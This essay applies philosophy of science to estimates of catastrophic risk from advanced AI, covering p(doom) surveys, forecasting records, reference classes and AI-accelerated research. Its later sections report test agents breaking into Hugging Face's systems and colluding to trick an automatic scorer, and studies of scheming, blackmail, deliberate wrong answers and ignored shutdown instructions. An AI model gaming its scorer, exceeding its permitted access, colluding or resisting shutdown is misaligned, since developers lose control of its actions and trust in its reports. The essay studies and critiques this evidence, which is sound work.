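The claim that chloroplasts descend from free-living bacteria leaves fairly little room for a theory nobody has thought of. It covers only ancestry, not how the bacterium got in or what kind of cell took it in. A new alternative would have to explain why chloroplast genes group with those of cyanobacteria if the organelle has no such ancestor. Biologists have revised much of Sagan's account, including the role of oxygen and the number of captures, without having to revise this claim.

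Claims about the past aren't always so safe. Laudan's list includes a geological theory that relied on a worldwide flood, and he points out that successful geological theories before the 1960s held that the continents didn't move sideways. But geologists already knew of the alternative, because Alfred Wegener had proposed moving continents decades earlier. Most of them rejected his theory until others had greatly modified it. Scientists can avoid this kind of mistake by looking harder for evidence that distinguishes between the theories they already have, which is easier than finding one they have never imagined.

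A fundamental theory of matter is much more vulnerable to alternatives nobody has thought of. It describes what everything consists of and what laws it obeys, so there are a huge number of ways it could be false. A successor can also agree with it in almost every case anyone has measured, as Einstein's theory of gravity does with Newton's. Physicists already have reason to expect a successor to at least one of general relativity and quantum theory, because the two can't both be exactly right. In general relativity, matter affects the geometry of spacetime, while quantum theory treats that geometry as fixed.

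Belief in atoms is safer than any theory of what they ultimately consist of. Magnus and Callender point out that nobody defended atoms by arguing that most atomic theories turn out to be true. Perrin and others offered evidence about atoms in particular, and such evidence persuaded even Max Planck, once a forceful opponent. Some successful chemical theories of the 1920s still assumed that the nucleus was uniform throughout. Physicists later found that it consists of protons and neutrons, and that these consist of quarks, but neither discovery was a reason to stop believing in atoms.

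## Whether claims about advanced AI can be justified in the same way

Perrin persuaded doubters that atoms exist by measuring their effects. Nobody can measure the effects of a catastrophe that hasn't happened, but many people now estimate the probability that advanced AI (systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work) will kill everyone or permanently escape human control. Researchers often call a person's estimate their "p(doom)".

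Estimates of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe vary widely. According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), 1,321 AI researchers who answered a survey question about human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment gave probabilities from 0% to 100%. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction or a catastrophic derailment of civilisation at about one in three. According to NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026), he called this an intuitive assessment, not the result of a formal model. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI's dangers,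 acknowledges that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom), the probability of such a catastrophe.

The 10% in the first paper's title comes from asking 241 language models the survey question. The figure adds little evidence because the models have probably learned from much of the same text, which would make their answers no more independent than several newspaper reports of one measurement.

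### Three ways to defend a number

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on any of these probabilities. They say a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by appealing to similar past cases, to a theory from which the probability follows, or to her own judgement, but they think all three fail for AI.

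Car insurers can estimate risk well from past cases, though an estimate might vary by 20% depending on which records they use. For AI risk, people have suggested counting animal extinctions, industrial revolutions or accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) or lose control of it, which are the main things we don't know.

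Scientists can sometimes use theory to estimate the probability of an event that has no past cases. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and from these they can extrapolate how often much larger ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. By combining the two, they can estimate the risk of such a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor know of no comparable model for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power an AI system would need to match a human brain, but those estimates wouldn't show whether people could control the system.

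The remaining basis for such claims is judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events, spent months trying to persuade one another. Their estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 were as follows.

| Group | Lowest quarter, up to | Median | Highest quarter, from |
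|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | almost 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds. Unlike Ruth and Omar, they either lacked strong evidence or disagreed about what the evidence showed. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that had little to do with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, who call such probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers", read the forecasters' written reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer, such as that an AI system might cool the planet to make its computers run faster.

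They also suspect that the estimates of AI risk are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to go into AI safety or take up forecasting. A common scoring rule may also push unsure forecasters towards the top of their range, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens.

The point about who becomes a forecaster is good, but the point about scoring is weaker. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of some event is equally likely to be 10% or one in a million. Under the scoring rule, she gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 5%, which is also the answer the rules of probability require. She hasn't inflated her figure, though it may look high beside one in a million.

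### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

People who can't explain their forecasts may still deserve trust if they have been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that forecasters can have a good record and still make large errors about rare events.

Suppose that Fay and Grace each know the true probability of every event they forecast, and that these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Fay always reports the true probability. Grace does too, except that she reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, so she overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Both receive a logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened.

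Only one event in 100 has a true probability below 1%. On those events Grace scores worse than Fay by an average of about 0.0025, so over all events the gap is about 0.000025. Luck matters far more, because a forecaster's scores have a standard deviation of about 0.3 from one event to the next. Her average over N events therefore varies by about 0.3/√N, and this shrinks to 0.000025 only when N reaches about 144 million. For a floor of ε, the number of forecasts needed is roughly

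N ≈ 1/ε⁴

which is 10^8 when ε is 0.01. If the judges use squared error instead, it is roughly 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

The calculation is correct, but it assumes that Fay and Grace forecast different events. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 forecasts would give a 95% chance of showing that Fay was better. A more direct check is to look only at the events to which Grace gave 1%. Suppose there are 300 of them, all unrelated, and each really has a chance of one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen. If 1% were the right figure for each, the probability of that result would be only 0.99^300, or about 5%. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they say that nobody could detect such a habit from experience.

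A forecaster's record does little to justify her forecasts about AI, though. Grace's 300 unlikely events might be coups, bank failures and floods, and someone who exaggerates those risks may still be right about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an excellent election forecaster who announces without evidence that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe her, because being good at predicting elections needn't make her good at predicting alien landings. To use her record, we have to decide which of her past forecasts resemble the new one, so we face the reference class problem again.

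### The charge that nobody can test the theory

Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, told the Los Angeles Times that predictions of extinction are "better understood as prophecies" because they all depend on assumptions nobody can test. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar but more detailed charge against the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The three founded the AI company Mechanize, and they say other people expect its work to destroy the world.

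Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will give AI systems preferences very different from ours, much as evolution gave people a taste for ice cream that nobody could have foreseen. They conclude that such systems, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing what they want. Engineers can test their safety methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, but the methods must work the first time on systems that are strong enough.

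Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that makes predictions about earlier systems, since no superintelligence exists to test. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes no such predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the friendliness of today's chatbots by pointing out that many different aims could lead a system to act friendly. The critics answer that a coworker who brings biscuits to the office might likewise be planning to poison everyone, but we rightly dismiss that idea unless we have specific evidence for it.

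They also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can shape an animal's behaviour only through its genes, which hold little information compared with its brain, whereas training adjusts every connection in an artificial network directly. They compare training to a child learning the values of a culture, which is a fairly predictable process. They also doubt that engineers will get only one try, because AI systems should pass through a long stage in which they can resist control in some circumstances but can't take over the world. Engineers could find and correct mistakes during that stage.

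The critics complain that the theory makes no predictions, but they also write that if it were true, we should expect to catch today's systems plotting, which we rarely do. These complaints don't fit together well. If the second is right, the theory does make a prediction, and the prediction is failing. If the theory predicts nothing about today's systems, their good behaviour can't count against it. The critics' best reply is that Yudkowsky and Soares have never said clearly whether the theory makes this prediction. As with Popper and natural selection, the fault would then be in how they formulated the theory, which they could fix.

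Whether a prediction is distinctive also depends on which rival view it is compared with. Someone who said years ago that AI systems would become general and act on their own made a risky prediction relative to the view that this was impossible. But that prediction doesn't distinguish her view from that of someone who also expected such systems and thought they would be safe.

In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the essay, one commenter replied to Barnett and colleagues that logical arguments count too. If a person can work out how a system could deceive its trainers, that is a reason to worry about future systems able to do the same, even if today's can't. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands a precedent, but it shows only that deception is possible. To estimate its probability, we need to know how often training produces a system that has both the ability and a reason to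 deceive.

### The case for giving a probability anyway

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that people should state probabilities even for unique events that nobody can model. His first reason is that percentages are clearer than words. An engineer might call it "very unlikely" that people will reach Pluto by 2050, and also "very unlikely" that they will reach another galaxy, though she has quite different probabilities in mind, which she could state as percentages.

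He denies that giving a numerical probability implies more knowledge than one has. The probability of heads is 50% for a coin known to be fair, for a coin biased in an unknown direction, and for an unknown process whose two outcomes a stranger has randomly labelled "heads" and "tails". We know much more about the fair coin than about the unknown process, but the probability describes only how likely each outcome is, and people can ask separately how much evidence it is based on.

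Alexander bases his main argument on Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters. Suppose they give a president a 17% chance of being impeached. Events they rate at 17% happen about 17% of the time, and an oil trader who uses their figure will do better over many decisions than one who uses another number. If someone denies that this figure is a probability, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" and use it in the same way.

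When a forecasting team gives an impeachment a 17% probability, people can judge the figure by checking the team's hundreds of other forecasts. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* objects that there is no comparable record for the end of humanity. The essay proposes asking of any probability whether evidence could show it to be wrong. John Graunt calculated in 1662 that about 36 in 100 London children died before the age of six, and if he had doubled the figure, anyone could have caught the mistake in the parish registers. If someone puts the probability that AI will end humanity, often called p(doom), at 30%, no outcome will show that it should have been 5%.

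No single outcome can correct an insurer's estimate either. But Maria's insurer can also look at thousands of other drivers, so the comparison depends on whether there are similar cases. The essay overstates its case when it adds that a figure outcomes can't correct gives no information about the world. People can criticise the reasons behind a credence before any outcome arrives, and a number sometimes makes this easier. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. She gives a 1% chance to a huge AI-assisted attack on the power grid, and says that such an attack would raise her estimate of extinction to one in 1,000. These figures contradict one another, though nobody would have noticed if she had called everything "very unlikely". The 1% chance of an attack already implies an extinction risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times her estimate.

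Alexander accepts that probabilities about AI deserve less confidence than those about rockets or elections. He says that someone with no knowledge should answer 50%, and that people who object to this figure show that they know something, such as how rarely new technologies destroy the world. Alexander's point about what people know does not depend on the 50% rule. That rule has the same fault Peirce found in guesses about the hair of Saturn's inhabitants, because it gives 50% to extinction this century and also 50% to extinction this decade.

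He also thinks it is reasonable to cite a scientist's p(doom), like climatologists' beliefs, as a sign that there are arguments worth reading. But climatologists largely agree, and they test their models against new measurements every year. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* criticizes journalists for assuming that the people who build AI know best how dangerous it is. Knowing how to train a system is relevant to what the system might do, but less so to how governments would respond or how hard it would be to kill everyone.

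Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree in principle with Alexander about unique events. They object to using these particular forecasts to make policy, so the two essays conflict less than their titles suggest.

### Starting from several reference classes

An economist could answer that many imperfect reference classes are better than none. Freitas-Groff collects several in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* for the risk from superhuman AI over 50 years. Some of his results for human extinction appear below. The averages give less weight to cases he finds less informative.

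| What he counts | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Species that die out when a much more intelligent one appears | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Known threats to humanity, such as asteroids and engineered diseases | 0–0.056% | 0.005% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Harm from existing AI systems, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0–0.10% | 0.07% |
| Products with serious defects | almost 0–58.5% | 2.3% |

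His prior for extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 depending on how he combines the classes, with averages between about 0.03% and 4%. His estimates of the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control are much higher, from 5% to 60%.

The estimate from earlier inventions shows how much depends on choices made before the counting starts. No invention has caused human extinction, so the frequency is zero, and Freitas-Groff has to add a prior. With the one he uses, n harmless inventions give a probability of

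0.5 / (n + 1)

that the next will be fatal. This is Carnap's formula with two kinds of outcome and λ = 1. Someone who counts seven broad categories of invention gets about 6%, while someone who counts 81 separate inventions gets about 0.6%. Those results lie close to the two ends of his range. Philosophers who tried to count past theories had the same trouble deciding what counts as one.

Nobody could discover that their own species had died out, so people would find no extinction in their past however high the risk had been. Some philosophers conclude that the historical record makes extinction risks look smaller than they are. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the anthropic shadow*, argues that the record is not biased in this way.

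Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering with a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a person needs to reach a high or low figure. In his table, a high figure depends largely on comparing AI's effect on us with our effect on other animals. Knowing this is useful because people can then argue about whether the comparison is apt. His averages are much less informative, because the first two rows differ by a factor of more than 1,000 and the data don't determine how to weight them. He recommends the priors only as a starting point.

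Narayanan and Kapoor use a reference class themselves in a later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its largest effects to take decades because businesses and institutions adopt new technology slowly. Someone who distrusts animal extinctions as a guide to AI should also be cautious about this comparison. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical post, objects that they move too quickly from saying that AI's effects will be gradual to saying that AI is like past technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor say they have not tried to quantify probabilities, though they have made predictions that could show whether AI is behaving as they expect. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan called threats to humanity's existence a valid concern and said he was glad that people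 study them. This is consistent with rejecting numerical estimates of their probability.

### A planet's first giant meteor

*Why They Disagree* (2025) maps the arguments on both sides, including the view that a valid probability requires earlier occurrences and a known mechanism. Requiring earlier occurrences is too strict. Suppose no meteor has ever struck a certain planet, and its astronomers see one the size of the Moon heading straight for it. They would be foolish to call their chance of extinction unknowable, because they can measure the meteor's path and mass, and they know from other collisions what that much energy does to rock.

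A critic of p(doom) can accept all this, and Bayesian reasoning too. The astronomers know the mechanism and lack only some quantities, such as the exact path. Every new observation helps to fix these, so their priors soon stop mattering. With AI, people disagree about the mechanism. Suppose one person thinks that AI systems behave well because training gives them good aims, and another thinks that capable systems behave well only until they could win a fight. Both expect good behaviour for now, so observing it doesn't help decide between their views, just as Belot's coin-watcher had trouble telling nickels from dimes. Each further year of good behaviour has a likelihood ratio of 1, so someone who starts at odds of 1:9 on the second view will still be at 1:9 after 20 such years.

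The same evidence can even make people disagree more. If an AI system finds thousands of security flaws in common software, someone who fears AI will probably become more worried, while someone who expects companies to use such systems to repair their software may become less worried. The convergence theorems don't guarantee agreement here, because they require evidence that distinguishes between the possibilities.

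One can object that p(doom) isn't an isolated question, because people who argue about it appeal to claims about algorithms, economics and politics, and there is plenty of evidence on those. The critic answers that both sides can accept this evidence and still disagree about the outcome. More data or computing power won't help if both views already fit everything observed so far. It would help if the two sides agreed in advance on some early sign and on which view it would support.

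The critic is right about two views that make the same predictions for everything before the catastrophe, but it is much less clear that the views people actually hold are like this. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Barnett and colleagues about how closely training controls a system's goals, and about whether engineers will have a long period in which to correct mistakes. Researchers can investigate both questions before a catastrophe, so the likelihood ratio needn't stay at 1.

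Theory can already help where part of the mechanism is physical. Vermeer and his colleagues at RAND examined what it would take to kill everyone with nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. They couldn't rule extinction out, but concluded that anyone attempting it would face large obstacles. Their work is evidence about these three routes, but weaker evidence about a system that might find another, which is the problem of the catch-all hypothesis again.

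### Explaining the past and forecasting an event

Evolution, endosymbiosis and the Big Bang show that people can be rightly confident of something that happened only once. That doesn't mean they can be equally confident of something that hasn't happened yet, such as a future catastrophe, because it has left no traces to examine. For endosymbiosis, biologists can look for traces of an ancient bacterium in the genes of a chloroplast.

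Being in the future isn't an obstacle by itself. Astronomers knew the date of the 1919 eclipse long in advance, because they had a well-tested theory and nothing was likely to disturb the Moon. The harder problem is that a theory about AI and a forecast about AI are different things. If C is the catastrophe and T₁, T₂ and so on are rival theories of how AI systems behave, including a catch-all, then

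P(C) = P(C | T₁) × P(T₁) + P(C | T₂) × P(T₂) + …

Suppose T₁ is the theory that training often produces dangerous aims that tests fail to reveal, and T₂ is the theory that tests nearly always reveal them. To use invented figures, a researcher's p(doom) is 50% if T₁ is true and 1% if T₂ is. With a credence of 20% in T₁ and 80% in T₂, her overall p(doom) is 10% + 0.8%, or about 11%. If experiments lower her credence in T₁ to 2%, her overall p(doom) falls to about 2%.

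Her credences in T₁ and T₂ can rest on the same kinds of evidence as a belief in common ancestry. Researchers can test many AI systems, compare the rival theories' predictions and check whether different methods agree. The 50% is different because, even if she were certain of T₁, she would still not know whether a catastrophe would follow. By contrast, once biologists accepted that chloroplasts descend from bacteria, they no longer doubted that the event had happened.

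Anyone estimating the risk from advanced AI would need to know, among other things, what people will do. In a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, a reader pointed out that we can calculate the risk from asteroids as if nobody would try to deflect them, and then calculate how much a defence would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, because it would not exist without human action, and companies work on making their systems controllable in any case, since customers want products that follow instructions.

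Two forecasters can appear to disagree about AI when they disagree only about what governments will do. Suppose both think the risk is 30% if governments do nothing and 1% if they act. One thinks governments are 90% likely to act, so her overall figure is about 4%. The other thinks they are 10% likely to act, so his is about 27%. The 4% is not a reason for governments to do nothing, since it is low only because the forecaster expects them to act. Hájek's suggestion of treating every probability as conditional helps here, because each forecaster would then state the risk separately for each government response. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also makes a conditional claim, about what happens if someone builds superintelligence.

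The outcome also needs a definition. The forecasting tournament covered extinction, the survey of researchers included permanent disempowerment, and Turner included the derailment of civilisation. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), in a version with later data, gives the average estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus as 5% for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 from all causes, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. These figures are for different outcomes, so they should not be treated as answers to one question. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves surveys the possible definitions, some of which depend on the loss of humanity's potential, or of the value we could have expected from the future. If the definition requires the loss to be permanent, no finite period of observation could confirm that a catastrophe had occurred, because people might still recover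 later.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which scores possible routes to disaster, warns that its scores can't be converted into a probability without a further model and evidence for that model. Anyone who wants a probability must first specify the event, the circumstances and the period. Cosmologists had to do something similar when they separated the claim that the early universe was hot from the claim that time had a beginning.

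### What would justify a policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think a government ban on releasing an AI model needs a stronger justification than a biologist's belief in common ancestry, because the ban makes people give something up. On their view, a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials who act on a forecast must be able to explain it to the people whose freedom they restrict, and "an expert feels that it is 10%" doesn't explain it.

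A particular worry is the practice of multiplying a doubtful probability by an enormous harm. With 8 billion people alive, a 1% risk of extinction amounts to an expected 80 million deaths, which could seem to justify almost any restriction. Even a 0.01% risk amounts to 800,000. If future generations count as well, a tiny probability can outweigh everything else. *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on the blog Reflective Altruism, criticises philosophers who give an implausible hypothesis a small but significant probability without offering new evidence for it, and then rely on the size of the stakes to make their case. The criticism is sound. Most of the alarming things a person can imagine deserve a probability far below 1%, so a 1% credence needs a reason as much as a 50% one does.

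*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) warns that demanding too much evidence can also be dangerous, because it may lead regulators to neglect serious risks. It recommends rough bands of probability where data are scarce. According to the paper, the method is useful mainly as a structured way to examine how harm could come about, and less for the final number. Even estimates as far apart as 800,000 and 80 million expected deaths are both compatible with spending a good deal on research and inspection, although they leave open how much.

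Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. They decline to discuss reasons why the forecasts might be too low, because only high estimates are being used to limit people's freedom. This is a reasonable rule for courts and ministries, but it is no way to find out how large the risk is. It also assumes that building the technology needs no justification, though if the danger is real, the builders impose it on people who never agreed to it. They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader asked how they could know this if forecasts in the area are so unreliable. They promised an argument in a later essay, and in *AI as Normal Technology* they argue that drastic measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies, but whether it will is as uncertain as the forecasts they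 criticise.

People who want drastic measures need to justify the measures as well as their claims about the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares favour an international treaty against developing superintelligence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) breaks their case into its parts and finds that most of it supports the claim that building superintelligence with current techniques would be catastrophic. To justify the treaty, they must also show that it is the best way to prevent the catastrophe and that governments must adopt it now. Their book argues for these two claims far less fully. Someone could be 90% confident of the danger and still oppose the treaty, perhaps because she expects some countries to break it in secret.

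Someone who thinks the danger improbable could still support other measures. *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, questions the extinction figures but argues for independent audits and for making sure that people can stop a system that misbehaves. Such measures would help against fraud and cyberattacks even if no lives were at stake, so a government could defend them without settling on a p(doom). Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies of this kind, which help across a range of possible risks and do some good even if the risk is negligible. One of their readers agreed but said the policies should also be good ones if the risk is high. An audit that finds a dangerous system does little good unless somebody has the power to stop the company from running it.

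## What present observations of AI can and cannot tell apart

People who argue about the risk from AI often treat four claims as one. Someone can be sure that AI capabilities will keep rising fast and still doubt the other three. Each claim also has its own main rival.

| Claim | Main rival | What to expect if the claim is true | What to expect if the rival is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities will keep rising fast | Progress will slow, or appear mostly in tests | Systems soon complete tasks that take people weeks | Scores level off, or rise while the systems become little more useful |
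| AI will speed up AI research | Research will run short of computing power, data or human judgement | Progress gets faster even without more people or chips | Progress stays fast only while companies add people and chips |
| Trained systems will act against their developers' intentions | Systems do as told, or pursue their tasks too eagerly | Unwanted behaviour carries over from one task to another | Misbehaviour stops when someone corrects the task |
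| This will end in catastrophe | People will notice problems and correct them in time | Failures outgrow people's ability to correct them | Failures stay small enough to correct |

### Scoring forecasts of progress

People can often score forecasts about AI capabilities within a year. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a system's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need to do the software tasks that the system completes at a given success rate.

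In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public to predict the best AI time horizon at 80% success by the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. The public's median forecast was already too low, and the other two could still be exceeded in the more than seven months left in the year.

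Other forecasters expected too much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in 2025, in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that progress on measurable quantities ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. Some of the results were:

| Forecast for 2025 | Predicted | Outcome |
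|---|---|---|
| Best score by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Date by which a leading AI company is worth $500 billion | June | October |

The 65% depends on how the graders combined the forecasts. They averaged the category scores because seven of the 15 forecasts concerned computing power. Averaging the individual forecasts gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The score for time horizons is also uncertain, because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. Progress ran at 66% of the pace on that graph, but at 104% of the pace in the model behind it.

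Bolder predictions did worse. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a forecast that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 2025, made with 60% confidence, and marks it as false. One failure is weak evidence against a forecaster who gave 60%, but it would be strong evidence against one who gave 99%.

These results are good evidence that progress had not already stopped, but much weaker evidence about how soon AI will match people at most work. The research group Epoch AI points out that someone who thinks the tests are a poor guide to this can expect it to take a long time without expecting slow progress on the tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts seem to hold such a view. Their median forecast was that systems would manage eight-hour software tasks by 2030. They expect AI to outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a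 reasonable cost around 2050, if it ever does. A high test score in 2027 would not show that they were wrong to expect a 20-year gap between the two.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in an earlier survey of the same panel that most forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. About half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

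### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that Claude leads a task when it can complete most of it from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes the index behind these figures as a prototype, which Anthropic built from Slack messages and other internal records.

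The index measures how much of the work AI does, which doesn't by itself show how much faster research goes. If an AI system did 26% of the work instantly and people took as long as before on the rest, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The speedup would be larger if the system also helped with the rest, as Anthropic says it does, and smaller if researchers spent the saved time waiting for experiments to finish.

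Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when such an acceleration would sustain itself, so that progress kept getting faster without any more researchers or computing power. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help people find better algorithms. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. On their figures, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises a system's score by about 0.065 points. Suppose that each point makes AI research x% more productive, and that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient. The first gain of 1% then leads to a further gain of

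0.065 × x%

This equals the first gain when x is about 15, which matches the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues give. They estimate that x has been about 9 since companies introduced coding agents. A 1% gain would then lead to a further 0.6%, then about 0.3%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. AI would be speeding up research, but the effect would die away unless companies kept adding people and chips.

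The estimate of 9 is rough, because it relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity. In METR's randomized trial of AI tools from early 2025, software developers took longer when they were allowed to use the tools. Cunningham and colleagues cite later surveys in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic's staff reported about 4 times. The trend is clearly upwards, but the people and tools differed, and nobody checked the later figures with a trial.

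The threshold of 15 is uncertain too. If 1% more research effort made algorithms 2% more efficient, the threshold would fall below 8, and research would already have passed it. Nobody outside the companies can rule this out, because published estimates of yearly algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold, for one stage of training in small models, to tenfold, for the whole process, and there are no published figures for what the companies spend on running AI systems for research.

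Some evidence supports the rival hypothesis. According to one estimate, only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments. If researchers need those experiments, a company that adds thousands of AI researchers will find that they all have to wait for the same chips. Matthew Barnett, one of the critics of Yudkowsky and Soares, cites "data and compute bottlenecks" in *RSI Is the New AGI*. But Cunningham and colleagues describe only one attempt to measure whether extra researchers can make up for a lack of computing power, and its results were inconclusive.

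Two of the paper's authors write in a note for METR (2026) that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming, and that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI is already speeding up the company's work but that fully autonomous AI development is "not inevitable".

METR published an assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Other researchers therefore can't check the conclusion as astronomers could by remeasuring the eclipse plates.

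### What an agent's misbehaviour is evidence of

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concludes that the agents' main apparent motive was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Stealing the answers seems to have mattered less. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way.

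The incident is strong evidence against the hypothesis that systems do as they are told. The instructions allowed only one method, and the agents wrote in their reasoning that the break-in was out of bounds. It is much less clear whether the agents were pursuing their assigned tasks too eagerly or had lasting goals that nobody wanted them to have.

The table shows how one such observation might change a person's mind. All the figures are invented for illustration.

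| Hypothesis about an AI agent | Credence before | Chance that it exceeds its instructions | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does as told | 60% | 2% | 7% |
| It pursues its task too eagerly | 30% | 40% | 68% |
| It has lasting unwanted goals | 10% | 44% | 25% |

The observation favours overeagerness over obedience by 20 to 1, but it favours lasting unwanted goals over overeagerness by only 1.1 to 1. In the same way, similarity between proteins favours common ancestry over chance, but not necessarily over convergence.

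The person's credence in lasting unwanted goals still rises from 10% to 25%, because the observation nearly rules out obedience and the two remaining hypotheses gain the probability it lost. So she is right to be more worried, and a colleague is also right to tell her that the incident hardly distinguishes between those two hypotheses.

Some details of the incident might distinguish them. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help other agents trick the scorer, which is odd if each was only pursuing its own task. But one researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they helped. The investigators had agreed with OpenAI not to examine how the behaviour arose in training.

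### Lessons from research on apes

A year before the incident, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) criticised the evidence that AI systems "scheme", meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers don't want. The paper, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and people took this as a sign of real language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it.

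Summerfield and colleagues think many studies of scheming repeat these mistakes. They say researchers rely too much on anecdotes, often omit control conditions, have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describe their results in terms of what a model "wants" or "pretends". In one study, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to certain questions, and it did. This may show only that models follow instructions. In another, a model blackmailed a fictional employee, but the researchers had written the story so that the model had no other way to reach its goal.

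They also suggest that a frightening story can make an ordinary result look sinister. A model told to finish a set of problems no matter what, and also to shut itself down, may sometimes ignore the second instruction. A model told to recommend one dessert, but also told that another is better, might waver between them in much the same way, and nobody would consider that dangerous.

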